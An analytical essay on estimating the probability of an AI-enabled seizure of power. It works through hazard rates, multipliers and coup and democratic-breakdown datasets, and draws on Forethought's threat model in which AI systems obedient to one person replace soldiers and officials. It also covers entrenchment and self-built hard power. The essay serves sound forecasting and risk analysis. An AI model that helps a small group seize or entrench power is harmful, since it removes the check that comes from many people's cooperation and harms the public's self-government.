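# Estimating the probability of an AI-enabled seizure of power from historical coup and breakdown rates

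## The problem and the terms it needs

An AI-enabled seizure of power is the illegitimate capture of a state by one person or a small group who use advanced AI for work that would otherwise require soldiers, officials and other supporters. No such seizure has happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to use. Political scientists have, however, documented the older ways in which governments fall. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and other records show when and how democracies collapsed. Forecasters can calculate annual rates from these records, but they need a series of assumptions to get from those rates to the probability of a seizure of power during the few years in which AI may come to replace the people rulers now need.

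In July 2025, the host of Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025) asked Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought research institute, about the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. He guessed "10% or something" for the United States. Based on existing political trends and ignoring AI, he would have said a few per cent, "maybe on like 2%". He was speaking off the cuff and did not derive either figure from coup data. But a forecaster needs to give the same two estimates, the risk without AI and the risk with it over a stated period. Working backwards from Davidson's figures shows what someone who accepts both must believe about AI.

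### Rates, probabilities and multipliers

The *annual hazard*, written h, is the probability that an event happens in a given year, given that it has not happened before. The condition matters. Rodríguez, in course notes on survival analysis (the statistics of the time until an event), defines the hazard as the event rate among those still at risk, and a democracy that fell last year is no longer at risk of falling. If h is the same every year, a country gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The probability that the event happens at some point in the T years is therefore

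1 − (1 − h)^T.

An illustrative hazard of 0.5% a year gives a 4.89% probability over ten years. Adding the yearly hazards would give 5%, which is slightly too high because a country that falls in year three cannot fall for the first time in year eight.

Hazards need not stay constant, and AI is a reason to expect that they won't. For a hazard that changes from year to year it is easier to add. The *cumulative hazard*, H, is the sum of the hazards of a period, and the probability of the event is

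1 − exp(−H).

Ten years at 0.5% give H = 0.05 and a probability of 4.88%, almost the same as before. The results differ slightly because the exponential formula treats risk as continuous, while the other formula treats each year as a single draw. The gap widens at high hazards. Three years at an illustrative 30% give 66% by the single-draw formula and 59% by the exponential one. With hazards of that size, a forecaster should convert each annual probability q into a continuous rate, −ln(1 − q), and add up the rates rather than the probabilities.

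A probability can also be converted back into an annual rate. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a protocol for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, gives the standard formula, in which a probability p over t years corresponds to a constant rate of −ln(1 − p)/t. Davidson's 2% over 30 years becomes 0.00067 a year, or about one event in 1,500 years. His 10% becomes 0.0035 a year, or about one in 285. Here the 2% stands in for a *baseline rate*, the annual hazard that a forecaster estimates from history before any adjustment for AI. The *hazard multiplier* is the number by which the forecaster multiplies the baseline rate to represent the effect of AI. Davidson's figures imply a multiplier of about 5.2.

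Dividing 10% by 2% would have given nearly the same answer, but only because both probabilities are small. The general rule follows from the exponential formula. Multiplying every hazard by m multiplies H by m. Since the chance of getting through the period is 1 − p = exp(−H), the new chance is exp(−mH), which equals (1 − p)^m. A probability p therefore turns into

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Medical statisticians routinely use this rule. *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis* gives an example in which 58% of patients on the control treatment survive two years and the research treatment multiplies the hazard by 0.85. Raising 0.58 to the power 0.85 gives 0.63, so 63% of patients on the research treatment survive two years. In an illustrative political case, a country has a 5% risk of breakdown over five years and a multiplier of 26. The rule gives a risk of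 74%, whereas multiplying the probability itself gives 130%, which is impossible.

*Translating Mortality Hazard Ratios into Remaining-Lifespan Measures in Older Adults* applies the same rule year by year to Japanese life tables. Its two warnings also apply to coups. First, the calculation assumes a constant multiplier rather than establishing one. Second, a multiplier from one study fits another population only if the outcome, the comparison group and the pattern over time are compatible. Epidemiologists have multipliers from patient data, but no AI-enabled seizure of power is on record, so a forecaster has to argue for a multiplier from indirect evidence.

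### One forecast, two views of AI

It is odd to apply the same multiplier of 5.2 to each of 30 years. This makes the risk to the United States about five times as high in the first year, before AI has replaced any soldiers, and no higher than that in the year when AI could replace all of them. Davidson does not seem to think the risk is constant, since in the Future of Life Institute interview he expects the world to "move through" a period of heightened danger and come out on the other side.

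Suppose that all the added risk falls in five of the 30 years and the other 25 stay at the baseline rate. A 10% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.9) = 0.1054. The 25 baseline years contribute 25 × 0.00067, or about 0.0168. That leaves 0.0886 for the five dangerous years, or 0.0177 a year (about one in 56). Dividing by the baseline rate gives a multiplier of about 26.

More generally, if an even multiplier M over T years produces a given total, squeezing the added risk into w of those years requires a multiplier of 1 + (M − 1) × T/w. For Davidson's two figures the results are these:

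| Years that carry the added risk | Multiplier in those years | Annual hazard in those years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.2 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 0.0092 |
| 5 | 26 | 0.0177 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.0433 |

Every row gives 10% over 30 years, but the rows differ over shorter periods. If the risk is spread evenly, the probability for the next five years is 1.7%. If the five dangerous years are the next five, it is 8.5%, and if they come later, it is 0.3%. The host asked Davidson about five years, but he gave no number. He called the question tough and said there was a risk, but only because AI might automate AI research and so speed up its own progress. He could not rule out automated research within three years, superintelligent AI under the control of a few people within four, and a seizure of power about a year after that. His reasoning fits the lower rows of the table much better than the top one.

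The choice of row matters for other countries too. For the illustrative country with a 5% baseline risk over five years, a multiplier of 5.2 gives a risk of 23%, while a multiplier of 26 gives 74%. Someone could reasonably accept that AI makes a bad year five times as likely but reject 26 times, without noticing that both multipliers came from the same forecast.

The arithmetic also depends heavily on the 2%, which Davidson offered loosely. If he had said 3%, the five-year multiplier would be 16, and at 1% it would be 58. The 10% is also ambiguous. The question was about AI-enabled coups, so the figure may leave out seizures of power in which AI plays no part. Including those would raise the multipliers from 5.2 and 26 to about 6 and 32. The guesses still have some value, but a forecaster can't treat a multiplier derived from them as a measurement.

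### The cooperation mechanism

The main argument for a multiplier well above 1 concerns the *cooperation mechanism*, the check on power that exists because rulers and plotters need many people to obey them. Forethought notes that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power across society. People's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited leaders throughout history. It also limits plotters, who have to persuade some soldiers to join them and the others to stay out of the way. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but only where they could keep the rest of the forces from intervening. Each person's choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do, so *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) models a coup as a coordination problem among citizens, officers and politicians who are unsure of one another. Forethought similarly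 explains that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their fellow soldiers to be loyal too.

AI might end the need for all these people. Forethought's argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts in the relevant fields and can control robots that fully replace soldiers, which is far beyond what existed when the report appeared in April 2025. A leader could have such systems built to obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force once AI could do the strikers' work, and a new ruler could later replace even the supporters who had helped. As long as AI only assists people, a leader still depends on those people. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson speaks of a "phase shift" at the point where AI can replace them. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be unconditionally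 loyal to leaders by default. It expects pressure to make them follow the law, but fears that this pressure will fail when leaders push hard, when the law is unclear, or when a crisis rushes deployment.

AI could do the work of soldiers and officials without removing the check on power grabs, if it also refused to take part in them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company's models should behave, says that power grabs have needed many people's cooperation and asks the model to think of itself as one of these "many hands". The model is to refuse to help with a power grab even if Anthropic requests it. If AI systems in armies and ministries reliably behaved like that, the multiplier might stay near 1. Davidson thinks it could eventually fall well below 1, because AI systems that maintain a balance of power would protect a democracy better than today's norms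 do.

Every coup and democratic collapse on record took place when plotters needed other people's cooperation, so the baseline rate already includes the restraining effect of that need. Researchers can compare rates between places where plotters needed more people and places where they needed fewer, but the historical record contains no case in which they needed nobody. How far the rate would rise in that case is a separate and much harder question.

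### Which event, and when

Forethought and Davidson use the term "AI-enabled coup" broadly, to cover a military putsch, an elected president who dismantles the constitution, and the head of an AI company who gains control of the armed forces. The historical record does not group these events together, so a forecaster needs narrower terms.

A *coup* is an organised, illegal attempt by people within the state or military to remove the head of government. Some attempts fail, so the rate of coups is higher than the rate of successful coups, and the figure of over 200 covers only successful ones. In an *incumbent takeover*, an elected leader removes the limits on his or her own power. Davidson calls this "autocratisation" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. His clearest example is Venezuela, which he describes as a pretty healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power. Over the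 next 10 or 20 years, nearly all the checks on the government disappeared.

A *breakdown* is a democracy's fall below a dataset's threshold for democracy, whatever the cause. Coups and incumbent takeovers can both cause breakdowns, so adding a coup rate to a breakdown rate counts some events twice. The overlap is partial because a coup against a dictator is not a breakdown, and neither is an incumbent takeover that stalls while the country is still above the threshold.

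*Entrenchment* is the lasting consolidation of power by a ruler or group that already governs without effective checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it alongside the danger of coups. The two could affect the data in opposite directions, because automated armies might make coups more likely, while AI that obeys a dictator might make that dictator much harder to remove. Davidson imagines Xi Jinping using AI to consolidate his control over China. In that scenario no democracy breaks down and no head of government falls, so the event would not appear in coup or breakdown datasets, however permanent its results.

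Davidson's 80,000 Hours interview also covers "self-built hard power", in which a group builds its own armed force and overthrows the state from outside. His historical parallels are new weapons and the British Empire's industrial advantage. This route has no close counterpart in the coup record, so a rate estimated from coups and breakdowns mostly leaves it out. A forecaster who thinks it likely has to add it separately.

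The remaining term, the *window*, means the years in which AI can replace the people a seizure of power used to need and lasting safeguards are not yet in place. It opens when AI is capable enough and institutions have come to rely on it, or when a small group can build up its own force without those institutions. According to Davidson, it closes once the AI systems throughout the economy, government and military maintain a balance of power. He does not claim that the risk would then be zero, since a population could still vote to give up its democracy. He does not say how long the window would last, so the five years in the worked example are illustrative.

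### The order of the steps

The conversion from a historical rate to a probability for the window runs as follows.

1. Choose the event, and find records that count that event. A coup rate cannot answer a question about entrenchment.
2. Estimate the baseline rate for the country in question. If the country has never broken down, its own raw frequency is zero, which is not a believable risk.
3. Test the rate against events that happened after the period from which it came.
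4. Carry the rate over several years. Equal hazards are only a starting point, because of *duration dependence*, the rise or fall of a hazard with the time since the last event or since the regime began, and the *coup trap*, the tendency of one coup to make another more likely.
5. Decide when the window opens and how long it lasts.
6. Choose a hazard multiplier and apply it to the years inside the window only.
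7. Allow for a *structural break*, a lasting change in the process that generates events, after which old rates no longer apply. A *switching model*, in which the hazard moves between a low and a high state, is one way to do this.
8. Compare the result with a *single-opportunity model*, which has no annual rate and multiplies the probabilities that an opportunity arises, that someone takes it and that the attempt succeeds.
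9. Combine the leading AI states, without assuming that their risks are independent.
10. Vary each choice and see how far the final probability moves.

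## Choosing which events to count

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that one person or a small group will use AI to take lasting control of the United States government during the forecast window. Failed attempts do not count, and neither does a general who holds the capital for two weeks. The route to power does not matter, so the person who takes control could be an elected president or an army officer. Nobody keeps a record of exactly this event, so the forecaster has to start from a record of similar events and correct for differences such as the country's wealth and long democratic history. To make those corrections, the forecaster needs to know what the record's compilers decided to include.

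### Attempts, successes and plots

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat a chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup counts as a failure because its leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

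Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, which gave them 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. They rejected roughly 800, including insurgencies and plots or rumours with no visible move to take power. They left out plots partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. They also dropped 52 self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes unconstitutional powers.

The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition. Its *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) says that a coup needs an initiator, a target with real control over national policy, a credible threat to that control, illegal or irregular means, and organisation. The perpetrators can come from outside the state, the target can be a legislature, and self-coups count. The Center also records conspiracies, which are plots that the authorities stopped before anyone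 acted.

The Cline Center classifies the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup. It counts the event both as a self-coup, because President Trump tried to displace the authority of Congress, and as a "dissident coup" by groups who had planned the assault. The event does not seem to meet Powell and Thyne's definition, since Trump was the sitting executive and nobody was trying to unseat him.

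Coup totals depend on which events are counted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) cites Powell and Thyne for more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950.

Neither total is final. The Cline Center has added 186 events to its list since December 2022, but that isn't a count of new coups. According to its release notes, it found 113 of them by checking other researchers' lists, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne announced that they too would soon revise their data substantially.

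News outlets' counts also differ. AFP's *Africa coups* (2025) counted ten successful coups in Africa in the five years to December 2025. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports military takeovers in 11 countries since 2020. Ten coups cannot have happened in 11 countries, so the two must use different definitions or periods. In late 2025, soldiers deposed elected governments in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar. In Benin, soldiers attacked the president's residence on 7 December and announced on television that they had removed him. International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) reports that loyal forces regained control the same day, with Nigerian air support.

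To turn counts into rates, a forecaster divides them by the number of country-years, one for each country in each year. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* uses Cline data for 1950 to 2021, in which 839 of 10,764 country-years had a coup attempt (about 8%) and 376 had a successful one (3.5%). *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* uses Powell and Thyne's data and reports 491 coups in over 12,000 country-years, or about 4%.

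Part of the gap between 8% and 4% probably comes from counting conspiracies as attempts. Baker and colleagues treat 198 of their 839 cases as weak attacks with few participants because they are labelled as conspiracies in the data. All 198 failed, which suggests that they were plots the authorities stopped before they began, since some weak attacks would be expected to succeed. Without these cases, the rate of attempts falls to 6.0%.

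For a forecast of actual seizures of power, the 3.5% is the closest of these figures. The rate of attempts is still useful because it caps how much AI could raise the rate of successful coups by making attempts more likely to succeed. In the Cline data, 45% of attempts succeeded, or 59% without the conspiratorial cases. Even if AI made every attempt succeed, the rate of successful coups would rise by a factor of 2.2, or 1.7 without those cases. A global multiplier of 26 would therefore also require many more attempts. In a country where attempts nearly always fail, better odds of success could account for more of the multiplier.

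Conspiracies may also deserve more attention, even though the data on them are unreliable. AI could let plotters act with fewer accomplices who might give them away, so some plots that would once have collapsed could become real attempts. Powell and Thyne's data are cleaner but don't show how many plots collapse before an attempt.

### Breakdowns of democracy

Lists of coups leave out most elected leaders who dismantle democracy. To include them, a forecaster needs records of democratic breakdowns, which depend on what the raters count as a democracy. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) compares the four main sources.

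- Polity rates countries from −10 to +10 on political competition, limits on the executive and related features. A score of 6 or more makes a country a democracy.
- Freedom House, a non-governmental organisation, has rated political rights and civil liberties since 1972 and classes countries as free, partly free or not free. Researchers often treat "free" as meaning democratic.
- V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) rates many separate elements of democracy, in some cases back to 1789. It sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies.
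- The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records whether a country meets specific conditions, such as competitive elections in which nearly all adults can vote.

Democracy ratings correlate fairly well, but their thresholds differ. The Lexical Index counted 66% of countries as democracies in 2019, while Freedom House counted 42% as free in 2020. About a third of the country-years that Freedom House calls "partly free" are democracies according to Polity. A fall from free to partly free can therefore be much milder than the word "breakdown" implies, and may not resemble a seizure of power at all.

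Treisman also sorted the breakdowns by cause. The Lexical Index comes with its own classification, and he coded 195 cases from Polity and Freedom House himself. A case counts as a coup if armed or security forces helped remove an elected government by violence or the threat of it. It counts as an incumbent takeover if an elected leader undermined democracy, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections.

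| Record | Period | Coup | Incumbent takeover | Civil war or invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | since the early 1800s | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| Lexical Index | since the early 1800s | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Freedom House | since 1972 | 23% | 76% | 1% |

Freedom House's figures look so different partly because its ratings start in 1972. In all three records, coups against democracies have become rarer, and incumbents now end more democracies than soldiers do. Treisman finds that coups fell sharply while incumbent takeovers continued at a rate that is not historically unusual, so the incumbents' larger share does not show that elected leaders have become more dangerous. For example, if incumbents end 0.8% of democracies a year throughout, while the rate for coups drops from 1% to 0.2%, the incumbents' share rises from 44% to 80% even though the combined rate falls from 1.8% to 1%.

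The mix of coups and incumbent takeovers matters because AI may not help soldiers and presidents equally. For example, if the breakdown rate were 1% a year and AI multiplied the hazard of coups by ten and that of incumbent takeovers by three, the total would be about 6% a year with Polity's shares and about 4.6% with Freedom House's. If AI helped incumbents more, Freedom House's shares would give the higher total. For the next few years the recent mix is the better starting point, though Treisman's data end before most of Africa's recent coups.

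Some episodes belong to more than one category. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament and suspended the constitution, and the military then ousted him. Treisman codes this as an incumbent takeover because the president acted first, while a list of coups would include the military's removal of him. Invasions are easier to deal with because they are not seizures of power from within. Six of Treisman's cases are western European countries at the time of the German conquests of 1939 and 1940, and including them would raise the apparent risk for stable democracies.

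### Whether the change has to last

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, and a single year below the threshold counts as a breakdown. People usually fear something more lasting from AI. The 2005 coup in Mauritania was successful but was not a lasting seizure of power, because the officers who took over went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from running.

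The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, scored the United States at +5 for 2020, just below its threshold for democracy, and at +8 for 2021. Anyone who applies the threshold mechanically will count a breakdown of American democracy and a recovery within about a year.

The Center has since lowered the score again, to 0 as of 20 January 2025, after the Supreme Court granted presidents broad immunity from prosecution in July 2024. It calls the change a "presidential coup" and includes it in its own list of coups as a success. The new score depends on the Center's judgement that the American executive now has unlimited authority, and other raters may disagree. Powell and Thyne's definition would exclude the event, because nobody illegally unseated a sitting leader. Polity's downloadable data stop in 2018, after which the project lost its US government funding, so a forecaster who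 uses the standard file will see neither drop.

Whether the United States has an unbroken democratic history therefore depends on which record is used. Someone who accepts Polity's latest score cannot ask about the hazard of a first breakdown, because by that score the country has already had one. The remaining question is whether the present government, or a later one, could use AI to make its power permanent.

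To estimate the probability of a lasting seizure of power, a forecaster can multiply the rate of successful coups or breakdowns by the share that lasted for some stated period, such as ten years. That share needs its own adjustment for AI, because it too comes from a time when rulers depended on other people to stay in power.

### What would count in China

China is not a democracy, so it could have a coup but not a democratic breakdown. If generals or senior officials used AI to remove Xi Jinping illegally, Powell and Thyne and the Cline Center would both record a coup. They would not record one if the party's leaders replaced him under the party's own rules.

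A coup against an autocrat usually leaves an autocracy in place. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the junta, which had itself taken power in a coup in 2023. The junta survived with the help of Russian troops, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). Powell and Thyne provisionally count this as a coup attempt. Had it succeeded, one group of soldiers would presumably have replaced another, and records of democratic breakdowns would not have included it. The rate of coups in autocracies can therefore help estimate whether Xi will lose power, but it is little help in estimating whether China will become less free.

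The other possibility, entrenchment of the kind Davidson imagines under Xi, has no good historical rate. The Cline Center might record it as a self-coup if the leader used illegal or extra-legal means to strip other parts of the government of power. If the legislature approved each step, it probably wouldn't appear in any dataset.

Entrenchment also has no obvious starting point in a country that already lacks effective checks. Forecasters might disagree about whether it happened years ago or has barely begun. The forecast needs a test that someone could apply later, such as whether any group inside the party or army could still remove the leader. Entrenchment also needs a separate forecast from a coup, even though a general who takes power with AI could use the same systems to keep it.

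### Which countries to compare

Coups happen mostly in countries quite unlike the leading AI states. Baker and colleagues compare country-years that had a successful coup with those that had no attempt. In the coup years, typical income per person was about 43% lower, the average Polity score was −4.0 rather than −0.5, and the regime had lasted about six years on average rather than 17. Breakdowns show a similar pattern. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) attributes recent democratic decline largely to the lower incomes and young institutions of many newer democracies. Treisman considers a breakdown in the United States extremely unlikely.

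So few rich, long-established democracies have fallen that a rate based only on them depends on one or two disputed cases. Treisman keeps all the democracies in his data and uses a statistical model to adjust for income and democratic experience. This uses far more evidence, but it assumes that Denmark's protections against a military coup differ only in degree from those that failed in Mali.

According to Forethought, the loyalty of soldiers keeps coups rare in mature democracies. If AI replaces those soldiers, a rich democracy could lose part of what made it safer than other countries, which is another argument for the wider comparison. A forecaster can account for this with either a higher baseline rate or a larger multiplier, but using both would count the same effect twice. The larger multiplier is better because soldiers' loyalty still protects the country until the window opens.

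### What a mismatch does to the result

The table below extends several rates over five years and then applies the multiplier of 26 from the earlier worked example. The last two rows use invented figures for how often rich democracies have successful coups (a tenth of the global rate) and how often a successful coup leads to lasting rule (one time in three).

| Event | Annual rate | Five years, no AI | Five years, multiplier of 26 |
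|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, any country | 7.8% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| Attempt, without conspiratorial cases | 6.0% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| Successful coup, any country | 3.5% | 16% | 99% |
| Successful coup, rich democracy (illustrative) | 0.35% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Lasting seizure, rich democracy (illustrative) | 0.12% | 0.6% | 14% |

On these inputs, a forecaster who uses the global rate of attempts to estimate lasting seizures of power in rich democracies starts with a rate about 57 times too high. Applying the multiplier then raises the estimate to near certainty. Few people would believe that result, so the forecaster may be tempted to shrink the multiplier until the answer looks reasonable. Lowering the estimate from 33% to 14% takes a multiplier of 0.37, which would mean that AI makes seizures of power rarer.

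## Estimating an annual rate for a country that has not broken down

The 0.35% annual rate in that table is invented, and a forecast for the United States needs a better one. The country's own record is little help because, apart from the disputed downgrades of recent years, American democracy has never broken down. A forecaster can either study democracies that did fail and estimate how a country with America's income and history compares with them, or work out what a long run of years without a breakdown implies, regardless of the country's other characteristics.

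### Borrowing from other countries

Treisman uses a survival model to estimate how the hazard depends on a country's characteristics. Each observation is one democracy in one year, and the version that uses Polity's ratings has 3,656 observations. The hazard follows a Weibull curve, which can rise or fall as a democracy ages. Nine predictors scale the curve up or down: income per person, economic growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns, the previous year's democracy score, whether the country has a presidential system, how democratic its neighbours are, whether the Cold War is over, and whether democracies have recently grown faster than other countries.

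Treisman reports the effect of each predictor as an exponentiated coefficient, which multiplies the hazard when the predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A coefficient below 1 means that the predictor lowers the hazard. In the Polity model the coefficient is 4.35 for each past breakdown and 0.92 for each percentage point of growth. The effects compound, so ten extra points of growth multiply the hazard by 0.92^10, or about 0.43. Treisman uses the growth coefficient to calculate how large a slump would make American democracy as fragile as Chile's in 1972, a year before its coup. Chile's estimated hazard was 234 times America's. Closing that gap would take about 65 points of lost growth, so the American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year.

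The model uses the natural logarithm of income, with a coefficient of 0.54, so doubling a country's income multiplies its hazard by 0.54^0.693, or 0.65. In 2018, the median Polity democracy had an income of about $15,900 a head, at 2011 prices, and the United States had $55,000. That difference multiplies the hazard by 0.47, so wealth only about halves America's risk relative to a typical democracy. Most of the remaining protection must come from America's long democratic history and lack of past breakdowns. When Treisman separates coups from incumbent takeovers, income appears to protect against both, with coefficients of 0.45 for coups and 0.56 for takeovers.

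The coefficient for years of democracy is harder to interpret because the Weibull curve also changes with a democracy's age, and Treisman's table of results omits the curve's shape parameter. The coefficient is 0.078, again on a logarithmic scale, which on its own implies that doubling a democracy's age cuts the hazard by 83%. In the Lexical Index model, the coefficient is so close to zero that doubling the age would, on its own, divide the hazard by more than a billion.

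Treisman's estimates for the United States, with the probabilities they imply over five years, are these:

| Record | Annual hazard | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 0.0004 | 0.2% |
| V-Dem democracy | 0.0007 | 0.35% |
| Freedom House | 0.006 | 3% |
| Lexical Index | 0.0000002 | 0.0001% |

These hazards come from the 2021 draft, so forecasters who quote them should cite it. In the 2023 article, Treisman still calls the probability of an American breakdown extremely low. According to Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, he repeated this in a talk that November but added that an erosion in the quality of American democracy was quite plausible.

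That distinction helps explain why Freedom House's figure of 3% is so high. It includes falls from "free" to "partly free", so it is closer to the risk of erosion than to the risk of a seizure of power. The Lexical Index figure is too low to be credible. It depends on that extreme coefficient for age and implies that American democracy would break down only once in five million years.

Polity and V-Dem are more useful here, and they give similar figures. When Treisman dropped the three predictors that had no significant effect from the Polity model, America's hazard rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0005. But a small change in the definition of democracy can change the estimate much more. V-Dem counts the United States as a democracy only from 1921, after women won the vote. That makes it a young democracy during the Great Depression, and the model's estimate of its hazard reaches 1 in 8 in the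 1930s.

Researchers also disagree about which predictors matter. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, find that unequal democracies are more likely to erode, a result they call robust. Treisman finds no significant link between inequality and breakdown. Both could be right, since erosion often stops short of breakdown. But the United States is very unequal for a rich country, so if inequality causes breakdowns, Treisman's main models understate the country's risk.

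### Using only the years without a breakdown

The alternative needs no data on income or institutions. Suppose that breakdowns arrive at a constant but unknown rate of λ a year. The chance of N years without one is exp(−λN). Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives each possible rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1), where a smaller value of a favours lower rates. After N quiet years, the forecaster multiplies each weight by exp(−λN), because a high rate would have made such a long quiet run unlikely. The chance of T more quiet years is the average of exp(−λT) under the new weights:

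∫ λ^(a−1) exp(−λ(N+T)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(a−1) exp(−λN) dλ.

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The lower one equals Γ(a)/N^a, where Γ is the gamma function, and the upper one equals Γ(a)/(N+T)^a. The gamma functions cancel, which leaves (N/(N+T))^a. The probability of at least one breakdown in the next T years is therefore

1 − (N/(N+T))^a.

Setting a = 1 gives all rates equal weight and produces a continuous version of Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for predicting an event from its past frequency. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) recommends it for events that have never happened. Setting a = 1/2 gives Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice of weights that gives the same answer whether the forecaster works with the rate or a transformation of it, such as the average wait. Setting a = 0 would again give a probability of zero, however short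 the record was.

For the United States, N is about 235, roughly the age of the federal constitution. Laplace's rule gives a 2.1% chance of breakdown over five years, and Jeffreys' prior gives 1.0%. The corresponding annual rates are about 0.42% and 0.21%.

Sevilla and Erdil developed the continuous version because the original rule's result depends on what counts as a trial. After ten quiet years, the original rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade if a decade is one trial, but an 11/21 chance if each year is a trial. The choice of trial length makes little difference with a record as long as America's. Yearly trials give a 2.07% chance of a breakdown within five years, and five-year trials give 2.04%.

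The value of N matters more. By V-Dem's count, the United States had been a democracy for only 98 years in 2018. With N = 98, Laplace's rule gives 4.9% over five years and Jeffreys' prior gives 2.5%. A forecaster who doubts that the politics of the 1790s are a good guide to the 2020s has a reason to prefer the shorter record, even though it raises the estimated risk.

With no breakdowns in the record, the result also depends heavily on the starting weights. Laplace's rule in effect adds one imaginary breakdown to the record, and Jeffreys' prior adds half of one. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule follows from an assumption of ignorance but doesn't justify that assumption. Forecasters know that rich, old democracies like the United States rarely fail, so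 2.1% is probably too high for a world without AI.

A forecaster can also set an upper limit on the annual rate. If the rate is h, the chance of N years without a breakdown is (1 − h)^N, which falls to 5% when h is about 3/N. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* gives the 95% interval after no events as zero to 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. With N = 235, the upper limit is 1.3% a year, or 6.2% over five years. These are limits rather than estimates, and much lower rates fit the record better.

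### Pooling the quiet years of many countries

America's 235 years are too few to establish a very low rate, but a forecaster can add the experience of similar countries. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a 2020 blog post, counts 1,076 country-years in democracies that had already lasted 50 years, with no breakdowns. Rounded to 1,000 country-years, this record gives a five-year probability of 0.25% under Jeffreys' prior and 0.5% under Laplace's rule. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% a year, or 1.5% over five years. Skeptonomics' limit is slightly higher, at 0.34% a year, because its interval allows a 2.5% chance of seeing no breakdowns instead of 5%.

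Jeffreys' prior and 1,000 country-years give an annual rate of 0.0005, close to Treisman's 0.0004 for Polity. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because both rely on much the same countries and the same absence of failures.

Pooling also treats each country-year as independent evidence. Skeptonomics objects that a president usually stays for at least four years, and that a recession or a wave of uprisings can affect many countries at once. The 1,076 country-years came from only about 25 countries. At the extreme, counting each country only once, for 25 observations, raises the annual rate to 3.7%, which Skeptonomics considers far too cautious. Skeptonomics chose a range of 0.2% to 1% a year by judgement.

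The 50-year cut-off is also a problem because two datasets record breakdowns in democracies just past it. In Polity's data, Greek democracy broke down in 1915 after 52 years, and in the Lexical Index, Venezuela's did so in 2008 after 51. Using either record would put a failure in the pool of democracies older than 50. With Jeffreys' prior, one failure raises a in the formula from 1/2 to 3/2. For 1,076 country-years, this triples the five-year probability from 0.23% to 0.69%, or about 0.14% a year.

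Counting Polity's 2020 downgrade of the United States as a breakdown raises the estimated probability of a US breakdown within five years from 1.0% to 3.1% under Jeffreys' prior. With so few events, how one case is classified can affect the estimate more than the choice of formula.

### Beyond every observed failure

The United States is far richer, and has been a democracy far longer, than any democracy that Treisman accepts as having failed. Leaving out foreign occupations, he finds no breakdown at an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years of democracy. In 2018 the United States had more than twice that income and, by Polity's count, 218 years of democracy.

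Recent events have broken such records. The richest democracy to fail was Malaysia in Polity's data ($22,000), Turkey in the Lexical Index ($19,000), and Hungary in both Freedom House's and V-Dem's data ($26,000). All three breakdowns happened between 2014 and 2018. As countries grow richer, more democracies reach incomes that few or none had reached before, so there has been little chance to observe failures at those incomes.

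The limits also depend on what counts as a failure. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi observed in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Przeworski*, Przeworski says that only Thailand has since broken down at a slightly higher income. He doesn't count Hungary, presumably because he defines democracy as a system in which voters can remove governments, and Hungary's government has since lost an election. Treisman leaves out Polity's 2020 downgrade of the United States. He argues that it was inconsistent with Polity's own practice of keeping America's score for limits on the executive at its maximum throughout the McCarthy-era purges of federal workers. Anyone who accepts the downgrade has to move both limits past the United States.

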